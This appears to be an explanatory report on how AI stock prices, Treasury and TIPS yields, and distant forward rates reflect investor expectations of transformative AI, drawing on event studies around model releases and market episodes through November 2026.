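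When investors are too optimistic about growth, stockholders lose money, but bondholders earn a higher interest rate than the economy's later growth justifies. Bond buyers who made this mistake in January 2000 earned 4.25% a year after inflation, which increased the purchasing power of their investment by about half over ten years.

In 2000, high yields and high stock prices were both consistent with a boom, yet stocks were in a bubble. The apparent mismatch in 2026 isn't evidence of another bubble, because stocks can be reasonably priced at ordinary yields if investors expect rents instead of a boom. Ordinary yields have more room to rise, though. If the ten-year yield rose from 2.95% to 4.25% and expected profits stayed the same, a company that investors value with a 7.5% discount rate and 2% growth would lose about 19% of its value.

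The internet went on to change the economy, so the dot-com crash may have had a cause other than disappointing profits. In a 2009 model, Pástor and Veronesi suggested that a technology's success can itself make share prices crash. While few companies use the technology, its failure would hurt only a few investors, but once the whole economy is about to adopt it, its failure would hurt everyone. Investors then demand a higher return for holding shares, and prices can fall even as expected profits keep rising.

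In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) show that the model's main example produces such a crash only if the date for deciding whether to adopt the technology across the economy is fixed in advance. If companies can adopt it at any time, the risk builds up gradually and share prices keep rising. The theory also doesn't fit the historical record, in which Nasdaq companies' profitability fell sharply along with their share prices. Dot-com investors seem to have lost money mainly because the profits they expected didn't arrive.

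When Gutierrez and Ready wrote in March 2026, AI companies' prices and profits were still rising together. Chip stocks then fell in November, the same month Nvidia reported record profits, which looks a little more like what the 2009 theory describes. But the Bank of England attributes the market's volatility partly to changing expectations of future AI earnings, so the fall may be a milder version of what happened in 2000.

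### Could bonds and ordinary stocks be the mistake?

If AI transforms the economy within a decade or two, AI stocks may prove to have been reasonably priced or even cheap. The overpriced assets would be those whose buyers expected an ordinary future. Long-term government bonds are the clearest example, as Chow and colleagues suggested in 2023. Some investors who expect fast AI progress also consider slow-growing companies with high valuation multiples, such as large retailers, overpriced.

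Events since then have supported this view. The Bank of England observes that AI models have improved faster than many experts expected. Suppose someone bought a thirty-year bond at the end of 2022, at a real yield of 1.6%, that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment at maturity. Assuming a real yield of 3% in December 2026, the investment would have lost about a quarter of its purchasing power by then. Bond investors were clearly wrong about interest rates, but not necessarily about AI, because government borrowing and monetary policy also pushed yields up.

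Holders of long-term bonds would lose far more if a boom became certain. With 10% growth and a real yield of 11%, a bond that pays $100 in thirty years would be worth about $4, compared with $41 at a yield of 3%.

The argument about slow-growing companies starts from the same rise in interest rates. A retailer's stock costs 40 times next year's profit if investors use a discount rate of 6.5% and expect 4% growth. If the discount rate rose by three points and the growth forecast stayed the same, the multiple would fall to 18 and shareholders would lose 55%. The Bank of England found that stocks look expensive even without the main AI companies, which fits this argument because stocks outside that group would lose the most from higher rates.

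But the retailer's customers would also become richer in an AI boom. If it kept its share of their spending, its profits would grow with the economy, and with γ at 1 its shares would not lose value. Bonds lack this protection because their payments are fixed. The retailer's stock is overpriced only if other businesses would take some of its share of spending, or if γ is above 1 and faster growth lowers the value of stocks in general.

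High AI share prices are compatible with a small chance of a boom, so the case against bonds must be based on evidence about AI itself. Even an investor who studied AI progress and put the chance of the boom in the earlier example at 50% would want a real yield of only 4.3%, about what TIPS buyers got in January 2000.

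## How do stocks and bonds respond to the same AI news?

Real yields depend on many things besides AI, including deficits and monetary policy. An event study partly isolates the effect of AI news by comparing price changes around the dates of that news with price changes on other dates. Budget votes and Fed meetings aren't usually timed to AI releases, so their effects should roughly cancel out over many releases.

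The explanations in earlier sections predict different reactions when investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they expected.

| Explanation | AI stocks | Other stocks | Real yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth that most people share | Up if AI firms' share of the economy grows | Flat if γ is 1, down if γ is higher | Up |
| Rare, risky booms | Up if AI firms' share grows | Flat or down | Up slightly |
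| Larger rents for AI firms | Up | Flat or down | No change |
| Gains that bond buyers miss | Unclear, because the equity premium rises | Probably down | Down |
| Saving by the owners of AI | Up | Unclear | Up while companies build, down later |
| Safer government debt | No prediction | No prediction | Down, but less for TIPS than for ordinary Treasuries |
| Borrowing to build data centers | Up | Down | Up |
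| Different beliefs among stock and bond buyers | Up | Unclear | Little change |
| AI stocks as insurance | Up | Up slightly | Down |
| Stock buyers who overpay | Up too much | Unclear | No change |

AI stocks rise in most rows, so the reaction of bonds does more to separate the explanations.

### Yields fell around new models

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. They estimated the typical change in yields on each day around a release, then added up these changes over windows covering 15 or 30 trading days before and after the release. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see new models early. For example, the evaluator METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

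Long-term Treasury yields fell around these dates and were still lower six weeks after the release. The average decline was more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and it began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole reason.

Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to check whether chance could produce such a pattern. The permutation test repeats the calculation 5,000 times, replacing the real release dates with random dates from the same years, and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. The time-shift test keeps the release dates but slides the yield data forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This second test allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another, but it needs data from long after each release, so it leaves out everything after early July 2025.

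The table shows the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. These probabilities are adjusted for the higher chance of a false positive when many bonds are tested at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 "faster" releases | Permutation | 0.7% | 4.0% |
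| 17 "faster" releases | Time-shift | 3.0% | 12.0% |

The results are weaker in the longer windows, which contain more unrelated news. Suppose a yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day. The average over 30 non-overlapping windows would typically be off by about 6 basis points with the shorter window and 9 with the longer one, so an effect of 10 basis points would not be very clear in either. The true error is probably larger, because 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025 and their windows overlap a lot.

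The lower half of the table uses forecasts from volunteers on Metaculus, who predict when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests, including robotics and a conversation test designed to expose machines. Andrews and Farboodi call a release "faster" if the median forecast moved to an earlier date around it. This happened with 17 of the releases, and the median moved later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the faster releases.

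Over the shorter window, the ten-year TIPS yield also tended to fall more when the forecast date moved forward more, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Over the longer window the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On a second Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. But almost all of those changes came in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were more than 95% sure of the answer by the fall of 2023.

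### Could something else have moved yields?

Three of the releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by about a percentage point between mid-October and the end of that year, mostly because inflation was easing and investors began to expect the Fed to cut interest rates. A release in those weeks would look as if it had lowered yields. GPT-4 was released four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when investors were rushing into safe assets.

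Andrews and Farboodi tested whether their results depended on a few dates by dropping every possible combination of one, two or three. The results for the faster releases kept the same direction, but dropping some combinations of two or three dates made them statistically insignificant. Separate estimates for 2024 and 2025 also have the same direction, though the 2024 estimate uses only three faster releases.

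To check the timing further, they controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. They also drew their random dates from lists of Fed meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases and Treasury auctions, in case labs tend to release models around such events. The decline around faster releases remained significant for long-term bonds. These checks make it less likely that the releases merely coincided with other events, but 30 dates in three years are too few to rule out chance.

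### AI stocks hardly reacted

Nvidia's share price mostly followed its usual path around both faster and slower releases, even though the company sells chips to several of the labs and its shares should respond to AI progress. The same was true of the S&P 500. Andrews and Farboodi found significant departures only for short periods early in the window.

Nvidia's shares are so volatile that the test would miss even a large effect, so this result may be compatible with the prediction table even though it seems to contradict almost every row. If the shares typically move by 3% a day, the average over 30 separate windows of 15 days each side has a typical error of about 3%, so the average gain would have to be around 6% per release to be statistically significant. Thirty gains of 6% would multiply the share price by 5.7. New models could therefore account for a large part of Nvidia's rise without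 producing a statistically significant result.

Nvidia's shares rose enormously over these years, so their usual path is already steep. If investors already expected good models, each release would move the price only to the extent that it surprised them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress raises AI share prices, but it does weaken the argument that stock investors react to AI news while bond investors ignore it.

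### What would the fall in yields mean?

Andrews and Farboodi used the simplest kind of model to translate the fall in yields into beliefs about growth. They looked at forward rates, the rates investors can lock in today on loans that start in the future. For loans starting in ten years, the real forward rate fell by 0.098 percentage points more around releases than in other periods. The interest-rate formula multiplies growth, μ, by γ, so with γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points.

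Together, the 30 releases would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is implausibly large. With γ at 2 and impatience at 1%, the ten-year real yield of 1.36% in December 2022 implied expected growth of only about 0.2% a year. Subtracting 1.5 points from that would mean investors expected consumption to shrink, unless other news between releases had raised their expectations by about as much.

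The same fall in yields could mean that investors saw less risk of extinction. The average release would then have lowered their estimate of the yearly risk by 0.098 percentage points, and all 30 together by 2.9 points. Investors would have had to put the risk at 2.9% a year or more at the start, or become more worried between releases. The fall could equally mean that they saw a lower chance of an economy so rich that money no longer matters, since that would affect bonds in the same way as extinction.

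Ordinary long-term Treasuries gained more than TIPS around the releases. A lower risk of extinction should have raised both prices by the same proportion, because extinction would make both worthless. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that a lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the only reason yields fell. That lower chance could still explain the entire fall in TIPS yields if investors also came to expect lower inflation.

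Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields. Small differences in the growth rate compound, so this effect should be strongest for the most distant payments. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern. But their calculation treats the economy as one investor, so it can't show whether workers became more worried about their own incomes.

If Treasury yields fell because good AI news made government debt safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper too. This insurance is sold through credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. Five-year Treasury yields fell, but the fee for five years of protection mostly followed its usual path, with some exceptions early in the window.

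The evidence from corporate bonds is similar. If AI news reduced the government's default risk but not that of companies, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around the faster releases. It narrowed slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. AI news may also have made some companies safer borrowers, which would have offset part of any widening.

### How the result changed after 2025

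The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, including those from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose models anyone can download. Treasury yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average, which implied a decline in expected growth of 0.132/γ points per release, or 0.066 points if γ is 2. The 2026 estimate is about a quarter smaller, but it also uses different bonds and a different starting point for the forward rates.

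In the early result, yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases but tended to move in the same direction. This was a surprise, because yields were expected to move more than usual, sometimes up and sometimes down. Random dates that happened to fall near a few unrelated bond rallies could also produce this pattern, which is one reason the later checks matter.

In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi suggested that new AI models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. But yields fell most when Metaculus forecasters thought general AI would arrive sooner, which makes this explanation less convincing. Bond investors may disagree with volunteer forecasters, but the explanation requires them to have been disappointed by the same AI models that impressed the forecasters. The 2026 version of the paper therefore gives more space to economic models in which good AI news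 lowers yields.

### Open and closed models

Almost all the releases in that research were closed models, which customers can use only through the lab that owns them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many more open-weight models and covers 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025. The table shows how 30-year yields changed relative to their trend, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after.

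| | Ordinary Treasury | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Down 13–18 basis points | Down 7–10 basis points |
| Open models | Up 11–15 basis points | Up 7–9 basis points |
| Difference | 27–30 basis points | 15–18 basis points |

When Björkegren pooled the two groups, the average change was close to zero, so AI releases as a whole may have had little lasting effect on yields. That would make the implausibly large totals in the previous calculation less puzzling.

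The difference in yield changes between open and closed releases is better established than the change around either type. The rise in TIPS yields around open releases, for instance, is weakly significant at best. Expected inflation also rose around open releases and fell around closed ones, which accounts for nearly half of the difference in ordinary Treasury yields.

One explanation is that open models spread the benefits of AI more widely. Björkegren cites research showing that customers pay 70–90% less for open models than for closed models of similar quality. If a cheap open model forces every lab to cut its prices, households can expect to be richer, so yields rise. A better closed model might instead leave most of the gains with its owner. Open models also let more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may borrow to do it. That borrowing would raise yields even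 if nobody expected faster growth.

Open models are also usually further behind the best available model than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren split the releases by quality, by distance from the best model and by changes in Metaculus forecasts, and compared Chinese with other open models. None of these distinctions explained the pattern as well as openness did.

The weak result for the Metaculus split seems to conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's result. Mixing open and closed models in one sample could explain this, because if yields respond in opposite directions to good models of each kind, the responses would offset each other. When Björkegren looked at closed models separately, yields seemed to fall more if forecasts moved earlier, but the estimate was very imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi still found that yields fell around faster releases in a sample that includes 14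 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, though with less statistical significance.

Stock prices might help identify the reason, since competition from open models should hurt AI firms. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the S&P 500 all did worse around releases of open models than around releases of closed ones. With the 2025 releases included, the difference disappears for the S&P 500 and reverses slightly for Google and Amazon. Many of these estimates are too noisy to support a conclusion.

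### The natural rate rose, but not around AI news

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the rise in the natural rate, which they measured as the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. They estimated it by using four statistical models to remove the term premium from TIPS yields. Two of the models also adjust for how hard TIPS are to trade, and one of those two also uses surveys of forecasters.

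The natural rate rose by about one percentage point or a little more, depending on the model, from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch then counted only the changes from the day before certain kinds of news to the day after.

| | Change in the natural rate, average of four models |
|---|---|
| All days | +116 basis points |
| Around 52 fiscal policy events | +23 basis points |
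| Around 26 AI release dates | −28 basis points |
| Around Fed meetings | −23 basis points |

In the individual models, the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around AI releases. This would mean that AI news held the rate down while something else pushed it up. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle because none of the three kinds of news accounts for much of it. As with real yields, much of the rise came before ChatGPT's release.

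The ten-year TIPS yield fell by about 1.3 basis points a day in the AI windows, or nearly one percentage point over 75 days. The natural rate fell much less. The two measures cover different periods, but the comparison suggests that much of the fall in yields came from a lower term premium or from lower expected short-term rates over the next five years. Neither clearly reflects a belief that AI will transform the economy.

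Short windows let in less unrelated news. Christensen and Rudebusch argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to work out quickly what a new model means, so their reaction should appear within days. In these windows, the total fall in the ten-year TIPS yield is a little under 4 basis points per release, compared with 10 or more in the longer windows. The finding that yields fell around releases barely holds up in the short windows, where the fall in the TIPS yield and the declines in most of the natural-rate estimates are significant at the 10% level.

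It can also be unclear which day counts as the release. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi dated Google's Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024. In 2026 they used the release of its Flash version, which they dated to 30 January 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch corrected that date to 11 December. With an error of seven weeks, neither a three-day window nor a 15-day window includes the actual release.

### The DeepSeek shock

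DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It performed nearly as well as leading American models, anyone could download it, and DeepSeek appeared to have built it cheaply. When American investors reacted on 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

No event window is ideal for news that investors need time to understand. A three-day window around the release would miss this reaction. A window of 15 trading days would include it, but would also include Donald Trump's inauguration and his new administration's first tariff announcements.

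R1 was good news about what AI could do at a low price, which was bad for any firm hoping to charge a high one. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose slightly. This makes sense if AI share prices mainly reflect the rents that investors expect AI firms to keep, because a cheap rival threatens those rents while helping the companies that buy AI. The moves are hard to explain if AI share prices mainly reflect how much richer AI will make the economy.

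The ten-year Treasury yield fell by about a tenth of a percentage point that day, though it might have risen if investors had expected the benefits to reach customers soon. Investors often buy government bonds when stocks fall sharply, and some may have expected less borrowing for data centers. This single fall is weak evidence against the average rise around open releases that Björkegren found.

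### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On Thursday 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported fears that the victorious Democrats would slow data-center construction, on top of older worries about borrowing costs and an AI bubble. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that Nvidia was down 9% and the chipmaker AMD 15% during the day. It also cited an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the US data-center capacity expected for 2028.

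Robin Brooks, an economist who blames the rise in long-term yields on government debt, treated the week of the AI sell-off as a natural experiment. If AI had been pushing yields up, they should have fallen as the outlook for data centers worsened. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) found that two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the forward rate on a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not. Brooks concluded that investors were demanding extra yield because of the deficit, not AI.

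The distant forward rate is a reasonable measure of whether investors expect a transformed economy, which would affect the late 2030s and 2040s more than the next two years. It is less useful for measuring the effect of data-center borrowing, because a building boom that lasts until 2030 should mostly raise yields for the next few years, and those yields fell. News about construction permits may also change investors' views of Nvidia's sales without changing their views of what AI will eventually do.

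Other news also affected bond yields. On the Friday, the government reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, compared with forecasts of 70,000, and two-year yields rose by five basis points. Early in the month, the Treasury had decided against the immediate cut in long-term bond sales that some investors had expected, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). That decision would have helped keep long-term yields up whatever happened to AI stocks.

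The response varies from week to week. In the week to 16 October, the Nasdaq-100 fell by 5.5% and the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.24% to 5.09%, according to EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026). MarketWatch attributes October's fall in yields to investors panic-buying Treasuries as AI stocks dropped. Some of the fall in yields was probably mechanical, because funds were closing bets against Treasuries.

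On 12 November, bonds and technology stocks fell together. High inflation figures and the strong jobs report had convinced traders that the Fed would raise rates further. They put the chance of two increases by the end of January at nearly 70%, up from 11% a week earlier. The ten-year yield rose by 11 basis points that morning, to 5.10%, while Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive hurt technology stocks.

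| Date | AI and technology stocks | Treasury yields |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia down 17% | Ten-year yield down about 10 basis points |
| Week to 16 October 2026 | Nasdaq-100 down 5.5% | Ten-year yield down 15 basis points |
| Week of 5 November 2026 | Nasdaq Composite down 5.5% in one day | Ten-year yield down, distant forward rate not down |
| 12 November 2026 | Technology stocks down | Ten-year yield up 11 basis points |

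Depending on which of these episodes an observer saw, they could have concluded that bad news for AI stocks lowers yields, raises them or leaves distant rates unchanged. Going by Christensen and Rudebusch's figures, the ten-year TIPS yield typically moves by about 6 basis points a day, or 13 over a week, so an AI effect of 5 or 10 basis points can't be distinguished from ordinary movements in any single week.

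One episode can still rule out a very large effect. If bond investors had been counting on an AI boom that added two percentage points to long-term yields, and the sell-off had halved its probability, those yields should have fallen by about one point. They did not fall by anything close to that in November. Either investors had priced in a much smaller effect, or the news about data centers barely changed their long-run expectations.

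### Which explanations gain and which lose?

The theory that AI will bring fast, widely shared growth fits the evidence worst, because it predicts that good news raises yields, though only slightly. In the earlier example, where a boom starts after ten years, raising the boom's probability by one percentage point adds about 3 basis points to the 30-year yield. Random movements could hide such a small rise, but they would have to be unusually large to turn it into a fall of 10 basis points. The theory of rare, risky booms fits slightly better because it predicts an even smaller rise.

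The evidence gives some support to explanations in which good AI news lowers yields, including the one in which bond buyers miss the gains from AI and the one in which households buy AI stocks as insurance. The contrast between open and closed AI models fits the first particularly well, because closed models seem more likely to concentrate the gains among a few owners. But neither explains why much of the fall in yields may have come from the term premium or from interest rates in the next few years. The theory that AI's owners will save more is harder to judge, because its early version predicted lower yields and its later versions predict higher ones during the boom.

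The explanation that government debt became safer now looks less likely, because insurance against default did not get noticeably cheaper. The idea that stock and bond buyers hold different beliefs about AI is also a little weaker. If bond buyers ignored AI, the bond market should not react to new AI models, but the evidence that it does is stronger than the evidence that Nvidia's shares do. Bond buyers could still be paying attention to AI and expect much less from it than stock buyers do.

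The behavior of stocks, especially in the DeepSeek episode, supports the rents explanation. That explanation does not account for the fall in yields around closed-model releases, but it does predict the pooled result near zero. None of these studies tests whether stock buyers overpay, since that would require comparing prices with profits that AI firms have yet to earn.

The release studies test the data-center borrowing explanation least well. A cloud company doesn't usually change its building plans on the day a lab releases a model, so borrowing could push yields up month after month without a visible effect around releases. The samples also end too early. Christensen and Rudebusch's sample ends in September 2025 and Andrews and Farboodi's in December, before technology companies sharply increased their borrowing and before the ten-year real yield rose by a percentage point in 2026.

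## Which prices say most about expectations of transformative AI?

In 2023, Chow and colleagues called it futile to infer expectations about AI from stock prices and recommended using real interest rates instead. Some of their objections to stocks have since weakened, because OpenAI dropped its cap on profits and Anthropic sold shares to the public. Real yields, meanwhile, have risen for many reasons besides AI.

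### The case against stocks

Chow and colleagues' most important objection is that extinction would make every share worthless, so a high price for a chipmaker can reflect only hopes that AI goes well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's October prospectus warns investors of “catastrophic or existential risks to humanity”, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus still plays the danger down.

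If buyers of Anthropic's shares saw a 20% chance of extinction before most of the profits arrived, they would pay about 20% less for the shares. But hopes of large profits can double or triple a share price, so the price could rise sharply even if every buyer took extinction seriously. Stock prices are therefore a poor measure of how likely investors think a catastrophe is, though this risk distorts them much less as a measure of expected profits.

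The profits may also never reach shareholders. In 2023, OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn. A cap makes a share price less informative, because investors who reach it earn the same amount however large the company grows. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The nonprofit that controls the company now holds equity instead, worth about $130 billion at the time. *Built to benefit everyone*, by the nonprofit's chair (Taylor, 2025), explains that it will receive more if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation. The additional equity would dilute other shareholders without limiting what they can earn.

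Anthropic's shareholders face a looser constraint. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders could do little if the company gave up profits for safety.

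Governments could tax an AI company's profits or take it over. The US Constitution lets the government seize private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the government might get control of Anthropic for much less than the $1.4 trillion the company was seeking in its stock offering. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of “political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action” over its views on safety.

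Share prices can understate how likely investors think the largest AI successes are, because governments might seize the profits. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without that risk, with $40 of the value coming from a scenario in which AI firms dominate the economy. If investors see an even chance that the government would confiscate the profits in that scenario, they will pay only $80. An observer who ignored politics would conclude that investors considered the scenario half as likely as they really do.

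Another objection, that the most important AI firms might be private, is now much weaker. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to go public and that SpaceX was about to list. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The shares reached $114.99 within hours, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at just over $97, or roughly $1.7 trillion.

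Choosing which shares to watch is still difficult. Anthropic's value rose by about three-quarters in the five months after June, when investors had valued it at $965 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed. An observer would have thought investors were becoming more optimistic about AI if they followed Anthropic, but less optimistic if they followed chip stocks that month.

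The objection about discount rates is as strong as it was in 2023. If γ is close to 1, we can still infer almost nothing from share prices about how fast investors expect the economy to grow.

A reader of the 2023 appendix pointed out a problem that Chow and colleagues had not listed. Nobody could observe what Nvidia, then worth about $400 billion, would have been worth without the prospect of an AI boom. Goldman Sachs' figures for the AI-related gain in stock values range from $14 trillion to $27 trillion for the same reason.

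Anthropic's share price depends almost entirely on AI, because the company has no other business. But the price could reflect expectations of useful AI rather than transformative AI. At a discount rate of 7.5% and profit growth of 2%, a value of $1.7 trillion requires yearly profits that start at about $93 billion, or 0.3% of US output. If the profits began only in ten years, they would have to start at about $190 billion, or 0.5% of output by then. So the share price doesn't require a transformed economy, even if Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, as Mowshowitz believes.

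### The case against bonds

Expected growth explains only a small part of the differences in real yields. In the 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues, it accounted for 21–27% of the variation in inflation-linked yields across countries and years. In a larger sample of real rates estimated from ordinary bonds, it accounted for about 1%. Deficits, central bank policy, the term premium and errors in measuring expectations can contribute to the rest.

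A yield is therefore hard to convert into a growth forecast. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to past real yields and later growth in four countries, though they warned readers not to take it too seriously. The line matches the US ten-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 with growth of 2.6% a year, and Britain's yield of −0.2% with 0.7%. Extending it to December 2026's yield of 2.95% gives growth of about 4%, which would be a remarkable boom. For the same yield, the interest-rate formula, with γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, gives about 2%, which would be ordinary for a decade.

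Chow and colleagues reply that an acceleration as large as transformative AI would outweigh everything else that affects interest rates. That is convincing if investors confidently expect growth of 10% or 30%, but much less so if they see a one-in-ten chance of it. At those odds, even a scenario that made bonds worthless would add at most 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year yield. The change in the federal deficit or the choice of the next Fed chair could easily hide an effect of that size.

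The people who set bond prices may also not share in the gains from AI. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so if a small elite expected to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save would raise interest rates. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

The wealth-weighting argument is strongest if the future winners are already rich or can borrow against their expected gains. A young engineer with valuable but unsellable shares in a private lab has little influence on Treasury yields. The argument about widespread benefits is weaker because GDP includes investment. Companies could raise output rapidly by building data centers and robots for one another while most households consumed little more than before. Chow and colleagues note that consumption is what matters for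 interest rates.

Expectations of fast growth and of extinction both raise yields, so a high yield would not show which one investors expected. This helps someone who only wants to know whether AI will be transformative, because the two effects add up, but it is a serious drawback for someone deciding whether to invest in AI companies or regulate them.

The link between extinction risk and yields is also uncertain. Some critics doubt that people would spend their savings if they feared the end of the world, since money is useful only if the world survives. Studies of nuclear fears during the Cold War don't settle the matter. Chow and colleagues write in their original post that people who worried more about nuclear war saved less, but in their paper they write that most of this research found that such people saved more.

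### What each price can answer

| Question | AI stocks | Long-term real yields |
|---|---|---|
| How much profit do investors expect AI firms to earn? | Good evidence, but a small chance of huge profits looks the same as a large chance of modest ones | Almost no evidence |
| Do they expect the whole economy to grow much faster? | Very weak evidence, because profits and discount rates rise together | Good evidence against confidence in a boom, weak evidence against a small chance of one |
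| Do they fear catastrophe? | Fear lowers prices, but hopes of profit can hide it | Fear raises yields, but so does expected growth |
| When do they expect AI to have these effects? | Little evidence, because one price covers all future years | Some evidence from comparing maturities, up to 30 years ahead |

Chow and colleagues were right to prefer bonds to stocks for judging whether investors are confident that transformative AI will arrive soon. But in 2026 the question is more often whether investors see a 5% or a 25% chance of it, and neither bond prices nor stock prices are much use alone for answering that. Several other measures can narrow the range.

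### AI stocks relative to other stocks

Comparing AI stocks with other stocks removes much of the effect of interest rates. In a reply to Chow and colleagues, one reader recommended chipmakers for this comparison because most are publicly traded, private competitors would struggle to displace them, and they benefit whichever AI lab wins. The reader noted that Nvidia's shares had risen about 161% in less than a year, compared with the 162% long-run return that Chow and colleagues had calculated for a successful bet on higher real rates.

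Comparing the two prices can also cancel out the effect of extinction risk, so that their ratio mostly reflects futures in which humanity survives. The same is true of the Treasuries and TIPS that Andrews and Farboodi compared. For stocks, the effect cancels only approximately, because AI firms tend to earn more of their profits in the distant future than other firms do.

However, removing extinction can make the ratio understate how likely investors consider extremely powerful AI. Suppose they see a 20% chance of such AI and think it would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Powerful AI then accounts for only 11% of the futures in which humanity survives.

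It is better to compare AI stocks with an index that excludes them. If AI stocks are 40% of an index and double while everything else stays flat, the index rises 40% and AI stocks gain only 43% relative to it. They would have to rise sixfold to double relative to the index. New listings also complicate the comparison, because adding Anthropic to an index increases AI's weight in it even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

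Both groups of stocks trade in enormous volumes. Their prices reflect expected profits into the indefinite future but don't show which year investors expect them. In November 2026, chip stocks fell about 9% relative to the S&P 500, which includes them. Borri and colleagues track which stocks rise when AI use grows. Neither the price fall nor their research measures how likely investors think transformative AI is.

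### Distant forward real rates

A forward rate, for a loan that starts in the future, follows from two ordinary yields. If a 30-year bond yields y₃₀ and a ten-year bond yields y₁₀, the rate for the last twenty years is roughly

f = (30 × y₃₀ − 10 × y₁₀)/20

This removes the first ten years, when the Federal Reserve's policy and the data-center boom probably matter most. It also makes a distant AI boom easier to see. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a boom after year 10 raised the 30-year yield by 0.6 percentage points, but it would raise the forward rate by 0.9 points.

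The table applies the formula to the monthly yields given earlier. The results are approximate because TIPS pay interest every six months, but the formula assumes a single payment at maturity.

| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield | Forward rate for years 11–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | −1.06% | −0.44% | −0.1% |
| December 2022 | 1.36% | 1.40% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% | 3.1% |
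| August 2026 | 2.40% | About 3% | About 3.3% |

The rise in the distant forward rate is the most suggestive evidence in bond prices that expectations of transformative AI have grown. Between December 2022 and August 2026, it rose by about 1.9 percentage points, compared with one point for the ten-year yield. If a possible boom or catastrophe after year 10 explained the whole increase, investors would have to see at least a 30% chance of it.

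The distant forward rate is only suggestive evidence, because it also contains much of the term premium. Investors who worry about decades of government deficits will demand extra yield on such long-term loans, as Robin Brooks argued after the November sell-off. The rate also rose by about 1.5 percentage points in the year before ChatGPT's release could have affected forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi found that distant forward rates have tended to fall slightly around the release of new AI models.

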